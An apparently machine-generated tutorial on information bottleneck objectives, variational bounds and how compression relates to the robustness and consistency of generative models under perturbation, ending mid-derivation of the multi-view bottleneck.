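# Information bottleneck training for robust and consistent generative models

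## What is an information bottleneck, and what is a robust generative model?

An information bottleneck is a training objective for models that turn an input into an output through internal features. It rewards features that help predict the output and penalises any other information they carry about the input. A generative model produces content, such as an image, a sentence, speech or a sequence of robot movements. Researchers who train generative models with a bottleneck hope the features will leave out details such as the grain of a photograph or a typing error in a question. A clean input and a slightly damaged copy should then produce nearly the same features, and the model should generate nearly the same output.

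In *The information bottleneck method*, Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) used information theory to ask what the "relevant" information in a signal is. In speech, for example, a transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave (it takes orders of magnitude fewer bits to specify), so a recording can be compressed much further if only the words matter. The existing theory of lossy compression required a distortion function, which sets in advance how heavily to penalise each kind of error, and nobody could write down the correct one for speech. Tishby and his co-authors replaced this function with a second variable that determines which information is relevant. For speech recognition the variable is the transcript, and for speaker identification it is the speaker's name, so different parts of the same recording are relevant to each task. The "bottleneck" is the limited set of codewords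 through which information about the second variable has to pass. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, trace the same optimisation problem back to Witsenhausen and Wyner, who used it for another purpose in 1975.

### Mutual information and the objective

Let X be the input, Y the output that the model should produce, and Z the representation, meaning the internal features that the model computes from X. The entropy H(A) of a variable A is the average uncertainty about its value; a fair coin has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

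I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Here H(A|B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Entropy and mutual information are measured in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms. Mutual information is zero exactly when A and B are independent, and it does not change when either variable is reversibly relabelled. A reversibly scrambled copy of an image therefore carries as much information as the original. Mutual information measures how much information Z contains, but not how easily the rest of the network can extract it.

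The encoder is the part of the model that computes Z from X, without access to Y. The three variables therefore form a chain, Y – X – Z, in which Z can contain information about Y only through X. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, implies that I(Z;Y) cannot exceed either I(X;Y) or I(Z;X). The trained model computes Z from X and then generates the output from Z, so any detail of X that is missing from Z cannot affect the output. If another connection carries X around Z to the output, this no longer holds, and the network has no bottleneck in the relevant sense.

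Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, write the objective in the form that most later work on neural networks follows:

maximise I(Z;Y) − beta × I(Z;X)

Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, call the first term relevance and the second complexity. Beta sets how heavily complexity is penalized. At beta = 0 the encoder can pass on the whole input without penalty, and as beta grows it has to discard more. In the original literature, Tishby and colleagues attached beta to the relevance term instead, so a large beta in their notation means little compression.

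If beta, the weight on compression, is too high, Z also loses information the task needs. When Alemi and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the error rate rose sharply once beta passed about 0.01. At that setting, Z carried less than log2(10), or about 3.3, bits of information about the image, which is too little to tell ten digits apart.

Neither mutual information term is easy to compute for images or text, so practitioners optimise a bound on the objective instead. Researchers also disagree about whether ordinary training compresses Z without an explicit compression term. Early experiments by Tishby's group reported a late phase of training in which I(Z;X) fell, but *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that Saxe and colleagues found no such phase in networks with ReLU units, a common kind of artificial neuron.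 Goldfeld and Polyanskiy add that I(Z;X) is typically either constant or infinite in a network without internal noise, so the early experiments must have measured something else, which they argue was the clustering of inputs with the same label. This dispute matters less for models that are deliberately trained with a compression term.

### Sufficiency, minimality and redundant information

The objective is meant to produce a representation Z that is both sufficient and minimal, as Achille and Soatto define those terms in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017). Z is sufficient for Y if I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y), meaning Z keeps everything in the input X that predicts the output Y. Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, because a copy of the input is always sufficient. Z is minimal if it has the smallest I(Z;X) among all sufficient representations.

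The gap between a copy and a minimal representation has a precise size. Federici, Dutta and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Robust Representations via Multi-View Information Bottleneck*, split the content of Z into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;Y) + I(Z;X|Y)

The first part predicts the output. The second is the information Z gives about the input once the output is known, which is redundant and which a bottleneck should remove. Ideally it is zero, and I(X;Y) = I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z). *The Conditional Entropy Bottleneck* (Fischer, 2020) calls this condition the minimum necessary information and notes that a representation can fully meet it only when the input determines the output, as in an image collection with one label per picture. A prompt with many acceptable replies does not determine the output, so most generators can only approach this ideal.

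A bottleneck discards details unrelated to Y, such as sensor noise, and can also discard details that correlate with Y but are not needed to predict it. *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, 2025) uses the well-known example of a network that learned to tell cows from camels by the colour of the background, green for cows and brown for camels. Once the animal's shape is known, the background adds no information about the label, so a representation can save bits by dropping it. This is true only if the shape is more informative than the background in the training data. If every cow stood on grass and every camel on sand, either feature would be sufficient alone, and the objective would not favour the shape.

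The word "redundancy" has another use in this literature. Federici and colleagues call one view of an object redundant with respect to a second if it adds no information about Y once the second is available. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* (2026) applies a related notion to models that take images and text as input. It treats the overlap between the two as an asset that training should amplify, since the text may still be enough to answer a question when the image is poor. This overlap is better called cross-modal redundancy, because it is information about the answer, whereas redundant information in the bottleneck sense is information about the input that does not help with the answer.

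### An example with four bits

Suppose X consists of four independent fair bits and Y equals the first. Then H(X) = 4 bits and I(X;Y) = 1 bit. Four candidate representations compare as follows.

| What Z keeps | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Objective | Value at beta = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four bits | 4 | 1 | 1 − 4 beta | 0.6 |
| The first two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 − 2 beta | 0.8 |
| The first bit | 1 | 1 | 1 − beta | 0.9 |
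| Nothing (a constant) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three are sufficient, and only the third is also minimal. No encoder scores higher than the third for any beta between 0 and 1, because I(Z;Y) is at most I(Z;X), so the objective is at most (1 − beta) × I(Z;Y), and I(Z;Y) is at most one bit. Above beta = 1, the constant encoder scores highest, and the model keeps no information about the input or the answer.

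If damage flips the last three bits of the input, 1011 becomes 1100. The minimal representation stays 1, as it does for all eight inputs that begin with 1, so no decoder can respond to the flip. Under the copying encoder, Z changes in three places. A decoder that reads only the first place would still answer correctly, but training doesn't guarantee such a decoder. If the second bit matched the first throughout a small training set, the decoder may have learned to read the second, and the same flip would then produce a wrong answer on any input from that set. Achille and Soatto prove a general version. For a sufficient Z and any nuisance N (a variable that affects X but is independent of Y), I(Z;N) is at most I(Z;X) − I(X;Y). With the last three bits as N, the bound is 4 − 1 = 3 bits for the copy and 1 − 1 = 0 for the minimal representation.

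In this example, flipping the first bit also flips the minimal representation. If X instead held three identical copies of the first bit, an encoder that reads one copy and an encoder that takes a majority vote would produce the same Z on every clean input and score identically on the objective. However, only the majority vote would give the correct Z whichever single copy was corrupted. Mutual information is an average over the training distribution, so it does not constrain what the encoder does on inputs outside that distribution.

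### The generators, and what X, Z and Y are in each

A variational autoencoder has an encoder that maps an input to a probability distribution over short codes, and a decoder that rebuilds the input from a code drawn from that distribution. Given a new code, the decoder generates a new output. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many small steps, usually guided by features of a text prompt or a reference recording. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, each conditioned on the text so far, and a vision-language model also conditions on features of an image. A robot policy maps camera images, often with a written instruction, to movements. Policies built on vision-language models are called vision-language-action models.

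| Generator | X | Z | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | An image or sound | The code | The same image or sound, rebuilt |
| Diffusion model | A prompt or reference | The features that steer the denoising | The finished image or sound |
| Language model | The text so far | The network's internal state | The text that follows |
| Vision-language model | An image and a question | Features of the image and question | The answer |
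| Robot policy | Camera images and an instruction | Features of the scene and task | The action |

The autoencoder is an awkward fit for this scheme because Y is simply X, so the two terms of the objective measure the same thing and there is no irrelevant part to discard. Alemi and colleagues therefore change the second term, so that the objective favours a code that carries much information about the content of X but little about which training example X was. Their bound on this objective has the same form as the loss of a variational autoencoder, with beta = 1 giving the usual loss. However, no outside variable specifies which information is relevant. Federici and colleagues point out that a higher beta therefore removes information indiscriminately and may remove what a later user needs.

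For text, it is more natural to let X be the past of the sequence and Y its future. *DRIBO* (2021), a bottleneck method for controlling robots and other agents that learn by trial and error, treats the optimal actions as the variable to preserve.

### Kinds of perturbation

Natural corruption is undirected damage such as blur, sensor noise or typing errors. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) defines it as a change in how an input looks that leaves its content intact. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular model fail. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) compares the measures of robustness to each. Corruption robustness is average accuracy over a collection of corruptions (75 in ImageNet-C, counting five levels of severity for each type), while adversarial robustness is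 accuracy under the worst change within a small size limit. A model can do well on average and still fail under the worst change. Fischer states that the link from compression to adversarial robustness is a hypothesis, which he tests by experiment but does not derive.

Distribution shift means that the inputs in use come from different circumstances than the training data. The inputs themselves can be undamaged, like a clear photograph of a cow on a beach. In the robot benchmark *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), moving the camera and changing the robot's starting position reduced policies' performance most. Irrelevant context is material that has no bearing on the task, such as a distracting instruction. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another robot benchmark, seven policies averaged 48.50% on a robustness score under distractor instructions, but hardly any scored near that average, and individual scores ranged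 from 0.36% to 71.65%.

A model can be insensitive to a perturbation because it ignores input it should use. When instructions were reworded in *LIBERO-Plus*, success fell by about 25 points on average, one of the smaller drops in the benchmark. *LIBERO-Plus* attributes this to the policies relying less on the instructions than had been assumed and taking cues from the scene.

### Robustness and consistency

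Robustness is how well a model maintains the quality of its output when the input is perturbed. Consistency is how similar the outputs, or the representations, are for a clean input and its perturbed copy. Measuring robustness requires a standard of correctness or quality, whereas measuring consistency requires only the two outputs or representations. The flip rate that *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes measures only consistency, because it counts how often a classifier's prediction changes between consecutive frames of an increasingly corrupted sequence, without using the true label. A model that always gives the same wrong answer therefore gets a perfect score, as does the constant representation in the four-bit example, whose best decoder is right half the time. Compression alone can produce consistency, so the I(Z;Y) term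 has to keep the shared answer correct.

Measuring robustness requires two scores, one on clean inputs and one on perturbed inputs. In *LIBERO-MOR*, the policy AVA-VLA succeeded in more clean trials than CogACT (95.00% versus 94.00%) but fewer perturbed ones (49.67% versus 58.33%), so choosing by the clean score alone would select the more fragile policy. *BRUCE* (2026), which tests scientific reasoning over damaged images, also reports the two accuracies separately and describes GPT-4.1 as "capable but spatially fragile".

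The two properties tend to go together. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, found that vision-language models change many answers when an image shifts by a few pixels or a question is harmlessly reworded, and that the answers that don't change are far more likely to be correct. But the two can move in opposite directions. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models under 19 types of corruption and found that mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy, through unstable switches from wrong answers to right ones. Some definitions of consistency also include correctness. *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* counts a model as consistent on a figure only if it answers every question about that figure correctly.

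Agreement between two outputs of the same model is even weaker evidence. In the robot policies studied in *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the same image features feed both a written plan and the action that follows it, so damage to the camera image reaches both. Across the study's image attacks, the average score for agreement between plan and action changed by at most 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a monitor that checked only for mismatches would have detected very little.

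Many generators also sample at random, so two runs on the same clean prompt can differ, and a fair test of consistency has to compare the effect of a perturbation with that ordinary variation. Comparing representations, which is also where a bottleneck acts, avoids this problem, but representations and outputs do not always change together. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that for 37.6% of images, at least one type of perturbation changed the answer, while in other cases the answer stayed the same even though the representation changed a lot. Pasting text over an image could shift the features almost as much as replacing the image with a different one. The larger models in the study were more accurate, but their representations drifted as much as those of smaller models or more.

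## How is the bottleneck turned into a training loss?

Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, needs a loss that a computer can evaluate on a small batch of examples and differentiate with respect to the network's weights. The two information terms in the objective I(Z;Y) − beta × I(Z;X) do not meet this requirement. Written as averages over the data, they are:

I(Z;X) = average of ln [p(z|x) / p(z)]

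I(Z;Y) = average of ln [p(y|z) / p(y)]

The encoder supplies p(z|x), the distribution over representations for one input, known as the posterior. The distribution of representations across all inputs is p(z), and computing it at even one point requires running the encoder on every possible image or sentence and weighting each result by that input's probability. Computing p(y|z) requires the same sum, and also the true probability of each output given each input, which the model is supposed to learn. Alemi and colleagues list two cases in which exact computation works, when all the variables are discrete, as in word clustering, and when they are jointly Gaussian, but neither case covers photographs or speech.

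The encoder also has to be noisy. Without noise, I(Z;X) is usually constant or infinite, so training cannot reduce it. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that a network without noise can store its input in arbitrarily fine variations of its features, even when later layers have fewer units. Noise hides the finest variations and makes I(Z;X) depend on the weights.

### The two bounds

The variational approach replaces each unknown distribution with one that a computer can evaluate, in a way that makes the direction of the error known. It relies on the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. KL(p ‖ r) is the average of ln(p/r) over draws from p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

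For the compression term, choose a reference distribution r(z), called the prior, and use it in place of p(z):

1. By definition, I(Z;X) is the average over inputs of KL(p(z|x) ‖ p(z)).
2. Replacing p(z) with r(z) adds ln [p(z) / r(z)] inside the average, so the average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)) equals I(Z;X) + KL(p(z) ‖ r(z)).
3. The added divergence cannot be negative, so I(Z;X) is at most the average of KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z)).

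The overestimate therefore equals the divergence between the average posterior and the prior. *Exact Rate-Distortion in Autoencoders via Echo Noise* (2019) removes this gap by using a different kind of noise, for which the mutual information has an exact formula.

For the prediction term, train a decoder q(y|z) to approximate p(y|z):

1. I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), which equals H(Y) plus the average of ln p(y|z).
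2. The average of ln p(y|z) exceeds the average of ln q(y|z) by the average of KL(p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z)), which cannot be negative.
3. So I(Z;Y) is at least H(Y) plus the average of ln q(y|z).

The entropy H(Y) depends only on the data, so training can ignore it. What remains is the decoder's log-likelihood, and its negative is the cross-entropy loss that developers of classifiers and language models already minimise. Together the bounds give the variational bottleneck loss:

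loss = average over examples of [−ln q(y|z) + beta × KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

Lowering this loss raises a lower bound on the original objective (up to the constant H(Y)). The bound can rise without any change in what Z contains if the decoder or the prior fits better. A reported penalty of 20 nats means Z carries at most 20 nats of information about the input, and possibly far less.

### The Gaussian penalty

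Most encoders of this type output two numbers for each dimension of Z, a mean mu and a standard deviation sigma, and the usual prior is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The divergence then has a simple formula. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, the paper that introduced the variational autoencoder, used it as their penalty, and Muñoz and Ramele (2026), in *KL Divergence Between Gaussians*, derive it step by step. In one dimension, the log ratio of the two densities is:

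ln p(z|x) − ln r(z) = −½ ln sigma² − (z − mu)² / (2 sigma²) + ½ z²

Over draws of z, the average of (z − mu)² is sigma² and the average of z² is mu² + sigma². Substituting these gives the penalty in nats:

penalty = ½ (mu² + sigma² − 1 − ln sigma²)

If the noise is independent across dimensions, the total penalty is the sum of the penalties for each dimension. A posterior with mu = 1 and sigma = 0.5 has a penalty of ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.82 nats. One with mu = 0.2 and sigma = 0.9 has a penalty of ½ (0.04 + 0.81 − 1 + 0.211), or about 0.03 nats.

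To see what is gained in return for this penalty, suppose that two equally likely inputs have means +mu and −mu and the same sigma, and that a decoder must guess which input produced a single draw of z.

| mu | sigma | Penalty (nats) | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.31 | nearly 100% |

The penalty is zero only when the posterior equals the prior, in which case Z carries no information about the input. Reducing sigma from 0.5 to 0.1 almost triples the penalty but improves the accuracy of the guesses by about two percentage points, so an encoder trained with a heavily weighted penalty would keep the noise. The third row also shows that the bound is loose. Two equally likely inputs can be told apart with ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so at least 0.12 of the 0.82 nats comes from the mismatch between a two-peaked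 average posterior and a single-peaked prior.

### Sampling and the training step

To compute the prediction term, the network has to draw a value of z from the posterior. An ordinary random draw gives no derivative with respect to mu and sigma, so the decoder's errors could not tell the encoder how to change. Kingma and Welling's reparameterisation trick takes the randomness out of the network. The program draws epsilon from a standard Gaussian, which does not depend on any weights, and computes:

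z = mu + sigma × epsilon

This z has the required distribution and changes smoothly with the encoder's outputs, with a derivative of 1 with respect to mu and epsilon with respect to sigma. If mu = 1, sigma = 0.5 and epsilon = −0.6, then z = 0.7, and raising mu by 0.01 raises z by 0.01. An older method estimates the gradient without the trick, but Kingma and Welling rejected it because its estimates varied too much from draw to draw. With the trick, one draw per example was enough in their experiments, which used batches of 100. The trick also works for other distributions with a location and a scale, such as the Laplace and logistic.

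One training step looks like this:

```
take a batch of pairs (x, y)
for each pair:
    mu, sigma  = encoder(x)
    epsilon    = draw from N(0, 1), one per dimension
    z          = mu + sigma * epsilon
    prediction = -ln q(y | z)              # from the decoder
    penalty    = sum over dimensions of
                 0.5 * (mu^2 + sigma^2 - 1 - ln(sigma^2))
loss = batch average of (prediction + beta * penalty)
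update encoder and decoder to reduce the loss
```

Sigma has to be positive, so Alemi and colleagues computed it as ln(1 + exp(a − 5)), where a is the network's raw output. If a starts near zero, sigma starts at about 0.007, and the encoder adds almost no noise until the penalty makes it add more. Each dimension initially adds about 4.5 nats to the penalty, or roughly 1,150 nats for the 256 dimensions of their digit classifier. At beta = 0.001, this adds about 1.2 to the loss, compared with a cross-entropy of 2.3 (ln 10) for a classifier that guesses uniformly among ten digits.

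After training, users can draw z once, average the predictions from several draws, or use mu without the noise. In a generator, drawing z at random adds to the ordinary variation between runs, which a consistency test has to allow for.

### The reference distribution

A fixed standard Gaussian prior is convenient, but it makes the penalty depend on where the encoder places its codes as well as on how much they reveal. For example, an encoder that returns mu = 3 and sigma = 1 for every input conveys no information, yet its penalty is 4.5 nats. A prior with a trainable mean would move to 3, reducing the penalty to zero. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, call the average penalty the rate and the average negative log-likelihood the distortion (for an autoencoder, the reconstruction error). They point out that a worse reference distribution raises the rate without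 affecting the distortion. A flexible learned prior therefore gives a tighter bound. If its divergence has no closed form, the program can instead evaluate ln p(z|x) − ln r(z) at the sampled z. Because the penalty depends on the prior, two models trained with the same beta but different priors may discard different amounts of information.

Even an ideal single prior has a drawback, because it charges for useful information too. A digit classifier pays even for the 3.3 bits that it needs to tell ten digits apart. The conditional entropy bottleneck, which Fischer introduced, charges only for information beyond the label:

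minimise I(Z;X|Y) − gamma × I(Z;Y)

Its trainable form replaces the prior r(z) with a reference distribution b(z|y) that depends on the correct output:

loss = average of [KL(p(z|x) ‖ b(z|y)) − gamma × ln q(y|z)]

During training, the reference for a picture of a 7 is the distribution of codes for sevens. If every 7 gets the same posterior, the penalty can be zero while Z still identifies the digit. Fischer calls b the backward encoder because it predicts Z from Y. When Y is a class label, b can be one Gaussian per class, but when Y is an image or a paragraph, b has to be a second network that takes the desired output as input. The trained model can make predictions without b.

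Since I(Z;X|Y) = I(Z;X) − I(Z;Y), minimising the exact conditional objective is the same as maximising I(Z;Y) − beta × I(Z;X) with beta = 1/(1 + gamma), so gamma = 1 corresponds to beta = ½. The two objectives differ only when they are approximated. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) shows that an unconditional prior gives a looser upper bound on I(Z;X|Y). The conditional penalty is also easier to interpret, because a penalty of zero means that Z contains nothing redundant, whereas the ordinary penalty alone is not enough to determine how much of Z is redundant.

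*Rethinking the Information Bottleneck* (2026) gives a small example of what the unconditional penalty does not measure. The input consists of two independent fair bits, the label C and noise N. An encoder that keeps only C and one that keeps only N both have I(Z;X) = 1 bit, so a penalty on I(Z;X) is the same for both. Given the label, the first retains no further information about the input, while the second retains one bit. The full bottleneck objective can still distinguish them, because its prediction term rewards only the encoder that keeps C. The example supports using the conditional form when a designer wants to control within-class variation separately, but it does not show that the ordinary objective picks the wrong encoder.

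### Position in the network and the choice of beta

The bottleneck can go at almost any layer, such as between the image encoder and the language model in a vision-language model. By the data-processing inequality, each layer of a network without shortcuts carries at most as much information about the input as the layer before it. A late bottleneck has less to learn because earlier layers have already refined its input features. But if those layers are frozen, the penalty cannot change how they respond to a damaged input.

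Alemi and colleagues placed the bottleneck late in the network for ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They fed the 1,536 features from the next-to-last layer of a trained network into a noisy layer of 1,024 dimensions, followed by a simple classifier. Without compression (beta = 0), the noisy layer carried more than 10,000 bits about each image by their estimate, and accuracy was 78.87%. With beta = 0.01, it carried about 45 bits, and accuracy was 80.12%. The original network, without the added layers, scored 80.4%. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes at most 10 bits, so nearly all the information in the uncompressed layer was not needed to identify the class.

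Nothing in the theory implies that a beta of 0.01 is right for another model. In the four-bit example, any beta below 1 preserved the useful bit, but the trained digit classifier with 256 dimensions began to fail just above 0.01. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy report that a version with only two dimensions still had a test error of 3.44% at beta = 0.1. Values for image autoencoders can exceed 100 because their prediction term adds up errors over every pixel, so it is much larger than a classifier's. If beta is very small, the encoder drives sigma towards zero and becomes nearly deterministic. In practice, developers train models with several values of beta and compare both terms of the loss.

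Another option is to set a target for the penalty. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) replaced beta × KL with gamma × |KL − C|, where C is the target in nats and gamma here sets how strictly the model must meet it, and raised C during training. A target in nats is easier to understand than a weight, but someone still has to choose it. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) objects that a hand-made schedule for C is hard to control across datasets. *Bounded Information Rate Variational Autoencoders* (2018) argues that penalizing a model for missing a preferred rate does not guarantee that it reaches that rate.

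### When the target is the input itself

For an autoencoder, x takes the place of y in the prediction term. This gives the loss of the beta-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable penalty:

loss = average of [−ln q(x|z) + beta × KL(p(z|x) ‖ r(z))]

Values of beta above the usual 1 make the posteriors of different images overlap more. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders*, link the larger sigmas that accompany this overlap to greater robustness. The drawback is that the decoder may receive a code for one image that resembles a code for another.

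The rate and distortion of Alemi, Poole and colleagues make the conflict precise. For discrete data such as digitised images, with H the entropy of the data, D the distortion and R the rate, they prove that:

H − D ≤ I(Z;X) ≤ R

D is therefore at least H − R. Once a model reaches this limit, each nat removed from the code adds at least one nat to the reconstruction loss. The ImageNet classifier could lose more than 99% of the bits in its noisy layer because the label did not depend on them, but an autoencoder has no such irrelevant bits.

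Burgess and colleagues measured which details disappear first. They trained a model to draw images of small white shapes from a noisy version of each shape's true position, size, type and rotation, while raising the permitted information from 0.5 to 25 nats. At 3.1 nats the model reproduced only the position. Size appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8, when the reconstructions were good. Position came first because misplacing a shape by a few pixels greatly lowers the pixel-by-pixel likelihood. The type of shape, which a person might consider the main content of the picture, came third. In a generator, compression therefore removes the details that affect the training loss least, and a user may care about those details.

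A powerful decoder creates the opposite problem, because the model can do well without using its code. At beta = 1 the loss is D + R, so a model that stores everything in Z can have the same loss as one that stores nothing there and whose decoder learns the data distribution by itself. Alemi, Poole and colleagues demonstrated this on artificial data in which the true hidden variable carried 0.5 nats. A model trained the standard way reproduced the data almost perfectly, but its code carried only 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model with a target rate of 0.5 nats, it reached 0.4999 and recovered the hidden variable's two clusters. A generator that doesn't use its code is consistent only trivially, like the constant representation in the four-bit example.

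### Hard capacity limits

A designer can also restrict Z directly, with no penalty term. Suppose the encoder must choose one of K codes from a fixed list, often called a codebook. Z then has an entropy of at most log2 K bits, so it cannot carry more than that about the input. A codebook of 1,024 entries allows at most 10 bits per token, or 320 bits for a sequence of 32 tokens. The actual amount can be lower. For example, if the encoder uses only 64 of the 1,024 codes, each token carries at most 6 bits.

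Unlike a KL penalty, this limit holds for any weights and any input, including damaged inputs. The penalty restricts an average over the training data, so the encoder can use many nats for an unusual input if it uses few for common ones. But the codebook doesn't encourage the encoder to use less than the full capacity. If a task needs 4 bits and the token holds 10, the remaining 6 can store background texture or noise without penalty. Choosing the nearest code is also a step function, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere, so training needs an approximate gradient.

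A token budget is a looser restriction. Some models compress an image or a recording into a fixed number of feature vectors, for example 32 where the original encoder produced several hundred. The budget limits the number of vectors but not, by itself, the number of bits in each. A vector of 64 numbers stored at 16-bit precision has room for 1,024 bits, so 32 of them have room for 32,768, about a hundred times the capacity of the 32 codebook tokens. If the numbers were continuous and free of noise, there would be no finite limit, for the reason Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give for ordinary layers. A small budget may still lead a model to drop information, because extracting many details from a few vectors is hard to learn, but this effect of training does not bound I(Z;X) unless the numbers are noisy or rounded.

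## How do clean and perturbed inputs come to share features?

The variational bottleneck loss has a prediction term and a penalty for each training example, and neither term compares that example with any other, including its own perturbed copy. If a clean photograph and a grainy copy get similar features, the similarity is a side effect of compression, which is called implicit alignment. In explicit alignment, the developer adds a loss term that compares the two directly.

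### Implicit alignment

The Gaussian penalty is smallest at mu = 0 and sigma = 1 for every input, so it pulls the means of all posteriors towards the same point and widens the noise around them. Both changes make the posteriors overlap more. Without the pull on the means, the encoder could multiply every mean by a hundred and make the noise negligible. The penalty discourages this because it grows with mu².

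Suppose a perturbation moves the mean by d and leaves sigma unchanged. The log ratio of the two densities at z is [(z − mu − d)² − (z − mu)²] / (2 sigma²). Over draws from the clean posterior, the first square averages sigma² + d² and the second averages sigma², so:

KL(clean ‖ perturbed) = d² / (2 sigma²)

A shift of 0.5 in the mean gives a KL divergence of 12.5 nats at sigma = 0.1 but only 0.5 nats at sigma = 0.5. The means are five standard deviations apart at sigma = 0.1, so a decoder could nearly always tell which input a single draw came from. At sigma = 0.5 they are one standard deviation apart, and many draws could have come from either input.

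The prediction term penalizes overlap between the features of training inputs that need different outputs. Compression therefore increases the prediction loss least when it removes details that do not affect the output, such as the grain of a photograph. If the perturbation changes only such details, and the encoder has learned to ignore them, d will be small.

### From similar features to similar outputs

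The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Two standard inequalities bound this distance between output distributions in terms of the divergence between posteriors. *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2019) uses the same inequalities in a proof about classifiers.

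1. The decoder applies the same procedure to a draw from either posterior. By the data-processing inequality for KL divergence, this cannot increase the divergence, so the two output distributions are at most as far apart as the two posteriors.
2. By Pinsker's inequality, the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence.

Together they give:

total variation between outputs ≤ √(½ KL(clean posterior ‖ perturbed posterior))

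For the Gaussian example, the right-hand side is d / (2 sigma). The table compares it with the exact total variation distance between the posteriors, which no decoder can exceed.

| sigma | KL for a shift of 0.5 (nats) | Limit from the inequality | Exact distance between posteriors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5 | 2.5 (empty) | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

At sigma = 0.5, a model that answers "cat" 90% of the time on the clean image must answer "cat" at least 40% of the time on the perturbed one. At sigma = 0.1, the limit on total variation distance exceeds 1, the largest value that distance can take, so it doesn't constrain the model's answers. A related bound for vision-language models uses effective mutual information.

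The guarantee holds only if the decoder takes only Z as input, with no connection that bypasses the bottleneck, and the model still samples z at inference. If the model uses mu without the noise, the two posteriors become separate points and the inequality no longer applies, however large sigma was in training.

Even when both conditions hold, the limit is useful only if the divergence is below 2 nats, and the divergence adds up across dimensions. A shift of 0.5 in each of 16 dimensions gives 8 nats at sigma = 0.5, which makes the limit 2. Total variation also ignores how alike two outputs look. Two images that differ by one shade in one pixel count as different outcomes, so a generator's outputs can look consistent even when the inequality gives no guarantee.

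Two posteriors that are both close to a shared prior must be close to each other, but this guarantees very little. If each posterior is R nats from the prior, Pinsker's inequality puts each within √(R/2) of it in total variation, so the posteriors are within √(2R) of each other. Total variation never exceeds 1, so this bound is informative only if R is below half a nat, which is less than the 0.69 nats needed to tell two equally likely inputs apart. A useful representation has to keep some inputs far apart, so whether clean and perturbed inputs share features depends on which differences the encoder ignores.

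### Why compression alone is not enough

The objective does not determine which of several equally informative features the encoder keeps. In the earlier example with three identical copies of the relevant bit, an encoder that reads one copy and one that takes a majority vote both keep one bit of clean data. Both score 1 − beta, so no choice of beta favours either.

Suppose that, after training, each copy flips independently with probability 0.1. The encoder that reads one copy is wrong 10% of the time. The majority vote is wrong only if at least two copies flip, which happens 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028).

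If the training data had included the flips, the encoders could have received different scores under the objective. I(Z;X) would still be 1 bit for both, but I(Z;Y) would be about 0.53 bits for the single copy and 0.82 for the majority vote. At beta = 0.1, they would score 0.43 and 0.72. The majority vote would score higher because the damaged examples reduce its prediction term less, while the compression term is the same for both.

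Compression can favour a fragile feature. If Z records whether the tenth decimal digit of a measurement is odd, it holds only one bit, but a minute change to the measurement can flip it. Mutual information does not depend on how far apart two inputs are, as Pensia and colleagues explain with a rescaling argument. Shrinking the data along one direction makes a perturbation of fixed size along that direction more damaging, yet the standard bottleneck extracts the same features. Zaidi and colleagues also note that a penalty on mutual information alone does not always give a representation every property it should have.

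### The multi-view bottleneck

Federici and colleagues developed the multi-view bottleneck for two views of the same object, such as two photographs from different angles, with no label available. The method also works with a clean input X and a perturbed copy X′. Let Z and Z′ be their representations. The content of Z splits into two parts:

I(Z;X) = I(Z;X|X′) + I(Z;X′)

The term I(Z;X|X′) is the information in Z that comes only from the clean view, and I(Z;X′) is the information that the perturbed view shares with Z. The objective minimises the first and maximises the second, and does the same for Z′ with the views exchanged.

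We can bound the clean-only part from above using the same method that introduced the prior into the ordinary penalty. Let m(z|x′) be the distribution of the clean representation given only the perturbed copy.

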